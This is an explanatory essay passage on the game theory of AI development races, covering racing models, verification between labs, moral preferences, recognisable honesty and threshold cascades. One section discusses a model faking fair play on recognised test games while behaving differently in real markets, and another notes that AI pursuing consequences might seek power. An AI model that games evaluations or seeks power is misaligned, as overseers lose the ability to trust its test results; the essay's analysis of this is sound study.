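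The race could also fall between the two pictures, with each new system adding some danger. The post's author considers this case in reply to a reader. Suppose the loser's AI can also cause the disaster, and each system independently has a 20% chance of causing it. If both sides build, the chance of disaster is 36%, and each side gets 0.36 × −9, or −3.24. A side that pauses alone still gets −2.60. Pausing is now better whatever the rival does, so two selfish players would both pause without needing to trust each other. With these payoffs, that holds for any risk per system above 1/9, or about 11%.

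*Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on a related claim. It accepts that the usual argument for racing has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that its proponents underestimate how much racing raises the risk. Racing leaves less room for careful development and makes opponents more likely to race too. Much of the disagreement about self-interest is therefore a factual one, about how much joining in adds to the danger when a rival is already building.

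### Racing with more or less care

Developers can also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that choice, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works and 0 after a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

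In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, the chance that the AI works times the enmity. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that is above 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher *μ* increases it, because differences in skill then matter more and teams gain less from skipping precautions.

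Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas with *μ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
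| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

They found, surprisingly, that information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A leading team that knows its closest rival is far behind can be careful, but one that finds a rival just behind it will cut precautions to stay ahead. When nobody knows who is ahead, the teams can't adjust their risks in this way. More teams usually add danger too, but when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal to winning, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and therefore reckless team wins.

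Halving the teams' enmity, as in the table, is the closest the model comes to a change of character. With five teams that know nothing about their capabilities, it reduces the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%, and no team has to act against its own preferences. But the teams in the model cannot agree to pause. Somebody always builds the AI, and each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do.

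*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes doom less likely but delays arrival. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms leads the industry to spend more on speed and less on safety, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. This contradicts the usual presumption in favour of competition. As with extra teams in the 2013 model, each firm has a smaller chance of winning, so it bears less of the risk it adds and has more to gain from pulling ahead.

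The number of firms also has a critical value, above which a firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The same happens in the threshold model at a 20% risk, where building against a rival that builds gives −1.80 and pausing gives −2.60. A chief executive can therefore call the race terrible and keep racing without being a hypocrite, and may sincerely want a law that slows everyone.

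The paper finds that if a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals also slow down, and all of them can end up better off. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, the rival would take the market instead. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. The paper also describes a possible benefit of a cautious public project, which could make private firms more careful.

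These results are about a model, and nobody has yet shown how many real firms would be too many. Caring about the public wouldn't remove all the pressure to race either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three factors in a firm's decision whether to race: its impatience, the danger it imposes on others and the contest for the prize. The contest would still matter to a firm that worried about everyone's safety, especially if it thought its rivals would use the prize badly.

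### The case for a lasting prisoner's dilemma

That last worry is central for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps even to a country only a few months ahead. He calls the hope for a safety treaty between the United States and China "fanciful". He thinks that by the time both governments take AI seriously enough to fear an accident, they will also see that falling behind could be permanent. The prize and the disaster therefore grow together in their minds, and if each becomes ten times larger, the threshold stays the same.

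He mainly objects that either side could break out of an agreement with a secret crash programme. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of weapons. A superpower that cheated by building a few hundred more could not have overpowered the other, so the agreement was stable. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to rebuild a small arsenal could threaten everyone else. He thinks a pause in AI would resemble the world with no nuclear weapons.

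A race can be a prisoner's dilemma even when everyone agrees that it is very dangerous, because a side that builds alone may have time to reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to be careful, for instance by waiting six months at a critical moment. Suppose a lone builder therefore faces a 5% risk, two racing builders face 20%, and domination by the other side has a payoff of −5. A side that breaks out alone then gets 0.50 on average, whereas at a 20% risk it would lose 1.00 and have no reason to try. If both race, each gets −3.40, and a side that pauses while the other builds gets −5.20. Mutual pausing still gives 0, so each side does better by building whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused.

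This version of his argument is hard to dismiss, but its weak point is the 5%. The country that breaks out has to stay ahead without anyone noticing and chasing it, and then has to give up some of its lead for safety. If its rival finds out early, it is back in the dangerous race. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies build a lead of perhaps two years and offer China a deal once China knows it has lost. China would have to accept permanent inferiority, and an attempt to get that far ahead would give it a strong reason to speed up first.

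*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives other reasons to expect the dilemma to last. Overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but fishing fleets meet every season and can punish cheats. As the fish run out, there is also less to gain by cheating, and everyone can see the stock shrinking. AI capability doesn't run out when people use it, a winner might secure its position in one round, and outsiders can't easily see how far a rival has got or how careless it has been. Nuclear weapons share some of these features, but nuclear tests can be detected from far away. A country that survived a nuclear attack could also strike back, while the loser of a race to superintelligence might have no way to retaliate.

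The same essay adds that the prize doesn't have to be real, as long as the people making the decision believe in it. By the same logic, if developers believe that racing makes them likely to lose control of what they build, the prize looks smaller to them and the game moves towards a stag hunt. This shift requires convincing evidence of the danger and knowledge that rivals have seen it too, but it doesn't require developers to become better people. The claim that there are no repeated rounds looks too strong. The final step to superintelligence may happen only once, but before then developers make many smaller decisions about speed and can respond to each other's.

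### When the players disagree or can't see each other

The threshold model assumed that both sides used the same estimate of the risk, *q*, but nobody knows its true value, and informed people disagree widely about it. If *W* = 1 and *D* = −9 as before, but A thinks the risk is 20% while B thinks it is 5%, B expects to do better by building whatever A does. A knows this, compares −2.60 for pausing with −1.80 for building, and builds too, so the more optimistic side's estimate determines what both sides do. For B to prefer pausing when A pauses, someone would have to convince it that the risk is above 10% or penalize building by more than 0.50.

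Doubt about what the other side believes can have the same effect. Suppose both sides put the risk at 20%, but A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's leaders are optimists who will build regardless. Then A can give B at most a 40% chance of pausing, below the 44% A needs. Two worried sides could race because neither knew the other was worried. The problem gets worse with many developers. If each of ten rivals has a 10% chance of being led by such an optimist, there is only about a 35% chance that none of them is.

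Verification is a different problem because a rival may promise to go slowly but keep racing in private. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem with two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Firms that "pace" advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

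Some invented figures show how the model works. Say that at top speed a firm raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances at half that speed. The firms discount future profits by 30% a year, and the risk of disaster is 7% a year while AI is ahead of safety. If both firms start level and must choose once between racing forever and pacing forever, the total values, in multiples of the starting yearly profit, are:

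| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| **Firm races** | 4.5 | 3.7 |

That is a prisoner's dilemma. But if the firms can watch each other, each can pace for as long as the other does and race as soon as the other speeds up. A firm that speeds up first then gets 3.7 instead of 4.5, less than the 4.0 it would get from pacing. Pacing becomes an equilibrium, although racing remains one too. So if firms can see and respond to each other's moves, the prisoner's dilemma becomes something like a stag hunt, even if they have no scruples.

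With these figures, both equilibria exist when the yearly risk is between 5% and 10%. Below 5%, the firms prefer a race to joint pacing, so they have no reason to agree to slow down, even though the public might object. Above 10%, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

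Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can see its rival's AI only when the rival releases it, a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds, and keeps it afterwards. In the example, pacing survives a delay of up to about two years if the yearly risk is 7%, but only about ten and a half months if it is 6%. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout is therefore sound if cheating stays hidden long enough, and how long that is depends on the danger and the profits.

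The 2013 paper found that information makes a race more dangerous because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so news of a close rival can only tempt them to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they learn that a rival has cheated, and a firm that expects a response has less reason to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. The rival would then have to trust the evaluator's reports, which may be easier than trusting a competitor's word.

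## How character changes what people do in a game

An honest head of firm A can affect a launch in two ways. She may test the product because she promised to, even though shipping it untested would earn more. And if the head of firm B knows what she is like, he may expect her to test and plan accordingly. Either effect can occur without the other, because he may not know that she is honest, or he may be fooled by someone who only pretends to be.

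### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out a formula for how morality changes a person's own choice. Their agent, homo moralis, cares partly about her payoff and partly about doing what would be best if everyone did the same, an idea from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. She maximises

(1 − *k*) × her actual payoff + *k* × the payoff she would get if the other player acted as she does.

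The weight *k*, her degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she is homo economicus, the selfish agent of economics textbooks. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, she would value A's options like this:

| | Testing | Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| **If B tests** | 3 | 4(1 − *k*) + *k* = 4 − 3*k* |
| **If B ships** | 3*k* | 1 |

If B tests, testing is better when 3 is more than 4 − 3*k*. If B ships, testing is better when 3*k* is more than 1. If *k* is above one third, both conditions hold, so she tests whatever she expects B to do, although the profits are the same as before. At exactly one third, she is indifferent.

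The two thresholds coincide only because a firm gains exactly 1 by shipping in either case. In a draft of their paper, Alger and Weibull (2012) use payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, and with these payoffs cooperation rises gradually as *k* increases. Two agents with the same *k* never cooperate if *k* is a quarter or less and always cooperate if it is two thirds or more. When *k* is one half, each cooperates with probability two thirds.

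A weaker conscience can still help in the stag hunt. With *k* = 0.2, A will test if A thinks the chance that B will test is above 25%, rather than the 50% that a selfish A needs.

### When morality survives selection

Even if some people have such preferences, they may lose out to people who don't. To find out when, Alger and Weibull imagine a large population whose members meet in pairs. People act on their preferences without seeing their partner's, and the preferences of those who earn higher actual payoffs spread through inheritance or imitation. A preference is stable if a few newcomers who behave differently would earn less than everyone else.

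The result depends on how often people meet others of their own type, which Alger and Weibull call assortativity. Let *σ* be the chance that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer of the same type. Suppose everyone tests and earns 3, and a few people who always ship arrive. A newcomer gets 1 when she meets another newcomer and 4 when she meets anyone else, so she averages 4 − 3*σ*, which is less than 3 if *σ* is above one third.

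When B tests, homo moralis values shipping at 4 − 3*k*, which is the same expression as 4 − 3*σ* with *k* in place of *σ*. An agent whose *k* equals *σ* therefore chooses whatever would give a rare group of newcomers the highest payoff, so they cannot do better than she does. Alger and Weibull prove that this holds for a wide range of games, as long as she has a single best choice against whatever the other player does. Evolution then favours a degree of morality equal to the assortativity.

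If each child copies one of its parents at random, someone with a rare type shares it with a sibling half the time, so *σ* is 0.5 and siblings would cooperate in this prisoner's dilemma. If strangers meet by chance, *σ* is 0 and selfishness is stable. At an intermediate value such as 0.2, selection favours some morality, but not enough to make anyone test.

*Homo moralis* therefore offers less hope for competing firms than for families. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) uses the theorem to suggest that if people are less likely to meet like-minded others in markets than in business partnerships or when writing papers together, we should expect them to behave less morally in markets. A firm can't choose its rivals the way it chooses its staff and suppliers.

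### Being recognisably honest

Alger and Weibull's agents can't tell who is moral. The philosopher David Gauthier made recognising who is moral central to *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a straightforward maximiser, who always takes the option that benefits her most, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps an agreement if she expects the other person to keep it too, and otherwise does what benefits her most.

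*Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) describes how Gauthier compared two opposing arguments about people whose characters everyone can see. The argument for straightforward maximising takes other people's behaviour as given. Whatever they do, the person who picks the best reply earns at least as much as anyone else. Gauthier replied that other people's behaviour depends on whom they are dealing with. Two constrained maximisers will agree to test and earn 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser earns only 1 because nobody will trust him with an agreement.

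Real people are only partly readable, or "translucent" in Gauthier's term. Suppose a share *r* of the population is constrained. When two constrained people meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained person meets a straightforward one, he fools her with probability *q*, so that she cooperates and he cheats. In every other case both defect and get 1. The average payoffs are:

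- Constrained: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, because recognition raises her payoff from 1 to 3 and being fooled lowers it from 1 to 0.
- Straightforward: 1 + 3*rq*, because fooling someone raises his payoff from 1 to 4.

Constraint has the higher average payoff when *p*/*q* is above 1 + 1/(2*r*). If half the population is constrained, constrained people must be more than twice as likely to recognise one another as to be fooled. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, they must be more than six times as likely. The table gives the average payoffs when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.3, which makes recognition about 2.7 times as likely as being fooled.

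| Constrained share | *p*/*q* must exceed | Constrained person earns | Straightforward person earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.65 | 1.45 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 2.41 | 1.81 |

When people can read each other this well, being honest loses money if fewer than 30% of them are honest and makes money if more are. This threshold applies to the people one actually deals with, so an honest minority can do well by seeking each other out.

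Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, accepts much of this model but argues that it doesn't show that constraint is a rational strategic choice. In his view, it may apply only to one rational person who enters a population of simple rule-followers. This matters because, as the table shows, if everyone is choosing a character at once, *r* depends on their choices, and an entirely honest population and an entirely dishonest one can each sustain itself. Choosing a character is then itself a stag hunt, and people can't use Gauthier's calculation to work out which equilibrium to expect.

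Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, also sees a likeness between constrained maximisation and theories of coordination. One of his examples is the Hi-Lo game, in which two players each get 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low" and nothing if they choose differently. Nearly anyone would choose "high", but a player who only looks for the best reply to the other's choice has no reason to until she knows what the other will do. She needs a way to ask what the two of them should do together, and Gauthier's constrained maximiser has one.

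Gauthier faces a harder question once the other side has already tested. A's head could now gain 1 by shipping, and her good reputation has already influenced the other side's choice. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many philosophers disagree, and say he has shown only that a person can benefit from being someone who sometimes acts irrationally. It may not matter who is right for predicting the launch, provided that she does keep her word.

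### Emotions that make a promise believable

The economist Robert Frank suggested how people might come to have such a disposition. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he imagines a thief who wants a $200 briefcase. The owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to recover it, so a rational owner would let it go, and a thief who knew this could take it safely. An owner known for his temper would go to court anyway, so the thief leaves him alone and he never loses the $300.

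Frank thought guilt does the same for honesty. Someone who would feel awful about cheating is a good partner even where nobody could catch her, as long as others can tell what she is like. He thought they often can, because feelings show in people's faces and voices in ways that are hard to control. A calculated promise lacks this advantage, because the person who made it can also work out when to break it.

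Frank expected some cheats to survive among honest people. Suppose checking a partner's character always works but reduces a person's earnings by 0.3. An honest person who checks can find an honest partner and earn 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. One who doesn't check earns, on average, 3 times the share of honest people in the population, which is more than 2.7 when that share is above 90%. Honest people then stop checking, so cheats earn 1 more than honest people and become more common. When the share falls below 90%, honest people start checking again, and cheats can deal only with each other. The population settles at around 90% honest.

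### Virtues that support one another

Gauthier and Frank mostly discuss two people at a time, while the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote *Aligning to Virtues*, is more interested in large groups, including groups of AI systems. He thinks that AI trained to pursue good consequences would have a reason to seek power, that fixed rules are too rigid, and that an obedient AI would help a bad user do harm. He would rather train AI to have virtues, which he describes as traits that let many agents cooperate while strengthening one another's virtues. Honest agents, for example, can trust each other and reward honesty in others.

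Suppose that in the firms' game, honest companies refuse to do business with a firm that promised to test and then shipped without testing, and the boycott lowers that firm's payoff by 2. Like the repair costs in the first section, this turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt. The honest companies have created a narrow incentive that even a dishonest firm will respond to. But each honest company may lose a useful supplier by joining the boycott, so somebody has to care about honesty before the incentive exists.

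The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* develops a similar idea about practices in which good actions tend to lead to more good actions. An engineer who reports faults candidly, for example, makes it easier for her colleagues to do the same. Ngo doesn't offer a model or an experiment, and he says his account of virtues needs much more work. He also accepts that virtues leave an AI more room for judgement, which makes it harder to tell whether the training succeeded.

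### Training models to be selfish or moral

Some economists have tried to train AI to have the preferences in Alger and Weibull's formula. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, play a trust game, an ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In the trust game, an investor hands over money, which grows, and the other player decides whether to return some of it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get very little.

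Lu and colleagues used six sets of payoffs for each game and ran 50 sessions. They then wrote 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma for each of two characters, one with *k* = 0 and one with *k* = 0.5, and trained a copy of the model on each set. The table shows how the copies played the prisoner's dilemma, next to results from an earlier experiment with 112 people. The last row gives the *k* that best fits behaviour in all three games.

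| | People | GPT-4o untrained | Trained as homo economicus | Trained as homo moralis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after a defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Estimated *k* | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The untrained model cooperated at about the same rate whatever the payoffs, so it hardly seemed to weigh them. Telling it in the prompt to be selfish or moral didn't fix this. Training clearly affected whether it returned cooperation, but neither copy learned its formula exactly. The selfish copy always cooperated when it moved first, even though its own predictions of the other player implied that it would earn more by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of examples caused this. In every session of the most unequal ultimatum game, the selfish copy also took 10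 points when a selfish player should have taken the 15 available.

The estimate for people, 0.10, is well below the one third that our prisoner's dilemma requires. But the same estimates include a dislike of ending up ahead of one's partner, with a weight of 0.24 on the difference in payoffs. If the other firm tests, someone with both motives would value shipping at 4 − 0.3 − 0.96 = 2.74, less than the 3 from testing. On these figures, the dislike of being ahead encourages cooperation more than Kant's question does.

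Lu and colleagues also tested the copies on tasks unlike their training, including one about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. On a scale of 0 to 100, the selfish copy's willingness to buy such a car was 20 if a family member would be riding in it and 87.5 if a co-worker would. The moral copy's ratings were 66 and 67, but the untrained model's were 66 and 71, so the moral training made little difference.

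In another task, two copies of a model repeatedly set prices for competing products. Two selfish sellers in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.93. Lu and colleagues ran the task three times for each pairing and prompt, with 300 rounds in each run.

| Average price in the last 20 rounds | Prompt stresses long-run profit | Prompt stresses undercutting |
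|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two selfish copies | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral copies | 1.64 | 1.44 |

In a later article, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu report that the moral training also made the model safer. Its score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, rose from 0.22 to 0.84. They also report that the selfish copies settled at the monopoly price, which doesn't match the 1.73 in the earlier paper.

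### Fakes and cheats

In the recognition model, constraint is never the better strategy if straightforward maximisers imitate honest people perfectly. An honest person is then as likely to be fooled by a cheat as to recognise another honest person, so *p*/*q* is 1. The ratio must be above 1.5 for constraint to do better, even when almost everyone is honest. Honest people therefore need signs of character that cheats find harder to produce, though they don't need to spot every cheat.

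Such signs may be hard to find in an AI system, where the blushes and trembling voices Frank describes are no help. Chen and colleagues consider a company that adds a layer to its model to recognise well-known games and play them fairly. They suggest varying the payoffs and descriptions so much that the company can't prepare for each case. They also point out that playing fair at the same rate whatever the payoffs is itself a sign of faking. This should catch crude fakes, but a model that recognised tests in general could respond to payoffs in a convincingly human way and still behave differently in a real market.

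Even a genuine virtue can be a handicap. One reader objected to Ngo that an AI committed to fairness and honesty would lose to one willing to do whatever it took. The objection applies to homo moralis with a *k* above one third. She tests even when she is certain that B will ship, and then gets 0. If people meet at random, she always earns 1 less on average than a selfish person, and the selection against careful firms described earlier can begin.

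Gauthier's constrained maximiser avoids most of these losses by refusing to cooperate with people she doesn't trust. Honesty doesn't require her to keep a bargain that the other side has already broken. But in the firms' case, she protects herself by shipping an untested product, and the customers bear part of the harm. Someone who thinks A owes its customers a safe product whatever B does will want A to act more like homo moralis, but must then explain how A can bear the losses.

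### Cooperation at other people's expense

So far, cooperation between the players has also been good for everyone else, but cooperation on prices is bad for customers. When homo moralis is one of two sellers and considers what would happen if both acted as she does, she will see that both would earn more by charging more. With the demand formula that Lu and colleagues used, two sellers with *k* = 0.5 would each charge about 1.71, compared with 1.47 for two selfish sellers. The moral copies charged less than 1.71 under both prompts, and less than the selfish copies did. They seem to have learned something more like general decency than the formula.

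Recognition can narrow people's loyalties further. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), people choose partners and can see each other's labels, such as group membership. In every stable outcome, people pair only with others who share their label. "Parochial" types, who cooperate fully within their own label, can help bring this about because they gain by leaving other partners to pair with each other. The ability to find good partners, which makes honesty advantageous in Gauthier's model, can therefore also produce groups that treat only their own members well.

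Ngo's list of virtues includes honor, and a reader asked whether he meant the kind that causes killings. A defender of virtue can answer that sellers owe honesty and kindness to customers as well as to each other, so a loyal cartel isn't virtuous. That seems right, but it means that it isn't enough for the players to keep their promises to each other. The public should welcome a strong sense of mutual obligation between two firms if they are agreeing to test their products, but not if they are agreeing to raise their prices.

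### Whether a virtue that pays is only an incentive

Gauthier, Frank and Ngo all argue that good character can be profitable. That doesn't make character just another incentive, because the reason people have a disposition can differ from what moves them when they act on it. Suppose B has tested, and A's head could ship without testing, with nobody finding out, and earn 4 instead of 3. A person who was honest only for the returns would ship. A constrained maximiser tests and gives up the extra 1. She acts against her narrow incentive, so she has a virtue in the sense defined in the first section, even if she would never have acquired it in a world where honesty always lost money.

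The objection is stronger over the long run. In the recognition model, honesty loses money when honest people are rare and cheats are hard to spot, so competition may leave few honest people in an industry. Rewards would then explain who remains in the industry, but not why each honest person acted as she did.

How easily a person could give up the disposition also matters. An executive who adopts honesty as a business strategy can drop it when the returns fall, and her partners should expect her to. Frank's account depends on people being unable to drop guilt in the same way, which is why he thought an emotion could make a promise believable when a plan could not.

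## How a few who act first bring others along

Honesty between two firms depends on what each expects of the other. In a larger group, people often look at how many others have already acted. An engineer with doubts about a launch may keep quiet if she would be the only one to object, but speak up once ten colleagues have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a simple model of such decisions in which each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she does.

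His example has 100 people standing in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if nobody else does. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in.

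Newspapers would probably describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. If every firm in an industry ships untested products, most of them might still be willing to test if others did. Likewise, in an industry where every firm tests, very few may be willing to do so alone.

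### Reading the tipping point off a curve

To work out how far a cascade will go, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* is acting now, everyone with a threshold of *r* or lower will act in the next round, so the next share is *F*(*r*). The share stops changing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Suppose A and B belong to an industry of several hundred firms, and each firm decides again at every launch whether to test. The firms' thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of the thresholds lie between 15% and 35%.

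| Firms that tested last time | Firms willing to test next time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 14% | 14% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 50% | 99% |

Neyman (2021), in *Social behavior curves, equilibria, and radicalism*, plots such numbers as a curve. The equilibria are the points where the curve meets the diagonal, where the share of firms willing to test equals the share that tested last time. Here they are at about 1%, 14% and 100%. Below 14%, fewer firms are willing to test than tested last time, so testing that starts at 10% falls to 7%, then 3%, and finally 1%. Above 14%, more firms are willing, so testing that starts at 20% rises to 31%, then 72%, and soon nearly 100%. The 14% equilibrium is the tipping point because even a slight push in either direction moves the industry away from it.

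Whether testing spreads depends heavily on whether the first firms to test keep doing it. If 10% of firms test once and then follow their thresholds, the practice dies out. But if 4% of firms, scattered at random through the industry, test at every launch whatever the others do, they draw in a few firms with very low thresholds. Those firms draw in a few more, and eventually nearly every firm tests. If only 3% always test, testing stalls at about 5% of firms.

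Granovetter found similar jumps when he changed how widely the thresholds varied. With an average threshold of 25 in a crowd of 100, the riot stops growing at about six people as long as the standard deviation is just under 12.2. Slightly above that, it grows to nearly 100, because a wider spread gives more people the very low thresholds needed to start a riot. Chance can have the same effect. If each crowd is a random sample of 100 from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, 37% of crowds contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% have exactly one such person but nobody willing to be second.

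Real people don't apply their thresholds so exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people sometimes act a little too early or too late. These errors made the result less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds, since someone with a threshold of 2 might join a single rioter anyway. They could also start a cascade in a group with no instigator. The outcome therefore depends less on any one person than Granovetter's example suggests, but groups can still get stuck in a pattern that most of their members dislike.

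### Hidden opinions and loud claims

In the model, people can see how many others have acted but not how many would like to. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding what one wants in order to fit in. He reports a survey from the 1970s in which 18% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 47% believed that most white people did. If people misjudge each other that badly, a small event that reveals their opinions can change behaviour quickly.

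Kuran thinks this is why revolutions come as a surprise. Neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979, and Kuran (1989) notes that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was surprised. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that a few weeks before the revolution of February 1917, Lenin was telling audiences he would never live to see one. The theory explains such revolutions better than it predicts them, because predicting one would require measuring opinions that people are hiding.

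Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, found a similar pattern in military coups. For his book *Seizing Power* he spent hundreds of hours interviewing people on both sides of coups in Ghana, which had ten attempts between 1966 and 1983. He sees a coup as a coordination game. Officers mainly want to be on the winning side and avoid bloodshed, so each tries to guess whom the others will support. He rejects comparing a coup to an election, which the more popular side wins, or to a battle, which the stronger side wins.

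This explains why rebels seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. An officer who doubts the announcement may still give in if he expects other officers to believe it. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers, partly because the government made itself look weak by broadcasting pleas not to cooperate with him. The Soviet generals who tried to seize power in 1991 had far more force, but they let Boris Yeltsin reach the parliament building, where he gave speeches while his allies spread rumours that the coup was failing.

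Ghana's officers also discovered that agreeing privately isn't enough. By 1978 nearly all the senior commanders wanted to remove President Acheampong, but it would have looked suspicious for them all to meet without him. Then he sent a general a letter criticising the command structure, which gave the general an excuse to call meetings, and the officers soon removed Acheampong without bloodshed. The meetings turned a widely shared opinion into common knowledge, something that everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Force still matters, because if the Soviet generals had caught Yeltsin at the start, he would have had no chance to rally anyone.

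### People whom others can count on

Richard Ngo, who wants to train AI to have virtues, draws on both Singh and Kuran to argue that someone who would support a cause however hopeless it looked helps it by more than adding one supporter. A pragmatist joins when the odds are good enough. Other people can usually tell that he would leave if the odds got worse, so they can't rely on him in their own plans. When everyone expects someone to act regardless of the odds, others have to plan around him. Ngo describes the attitude this requires using the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's idea of faith.

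The industry above partly supports this, because firms that never waver can achieve with 4% of the industry what firms that waver cannot achieve with 10%. But fanatics can be fixed points too, and Rawlings's coup worked by the same mechanism as a virtuous movement would. Ngo accepts that he has no simple rule for deciding what deserves such faith. He later added that popular revolts can behave like mobs and may not bring a better government. His argument becomes a case for virtue only if the person who won't be moved is also right about what she stands for, or at least willing to find out that she is wrong.

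Ngo also makes a more controversial claim about how people should decide. Suppose many citizens are at home, each deciding whether to join a march that will succeed only if enough of them turn up. Because they think alike, one citizen's decision to go is evidence that others are deciding to go, even though they can't see her. Ngo therefore thinks causal decision theory misleads people here. Under that theory, a person should choose whatever has the best effects and take as given anything her choice can't influence. He prefers theories that let her take the correlation into account, such as evidential decision theory, under which she judges each choice by what she should expect to happen if she makes it.

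The evidential and causal views can give different advice in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose A thinks B will match A's choice with probability *c*, whether A tests or ships. On the evidential view, testing is worth 3*c* and shipping is worth 4(1 − *c*) + *c*, or 4 − 3*c*, so A should test if *c* is above two thirds. On the causal view, A's choice has no effect on B's, so A should ship, because shipping earns A 1 more whatever B does.

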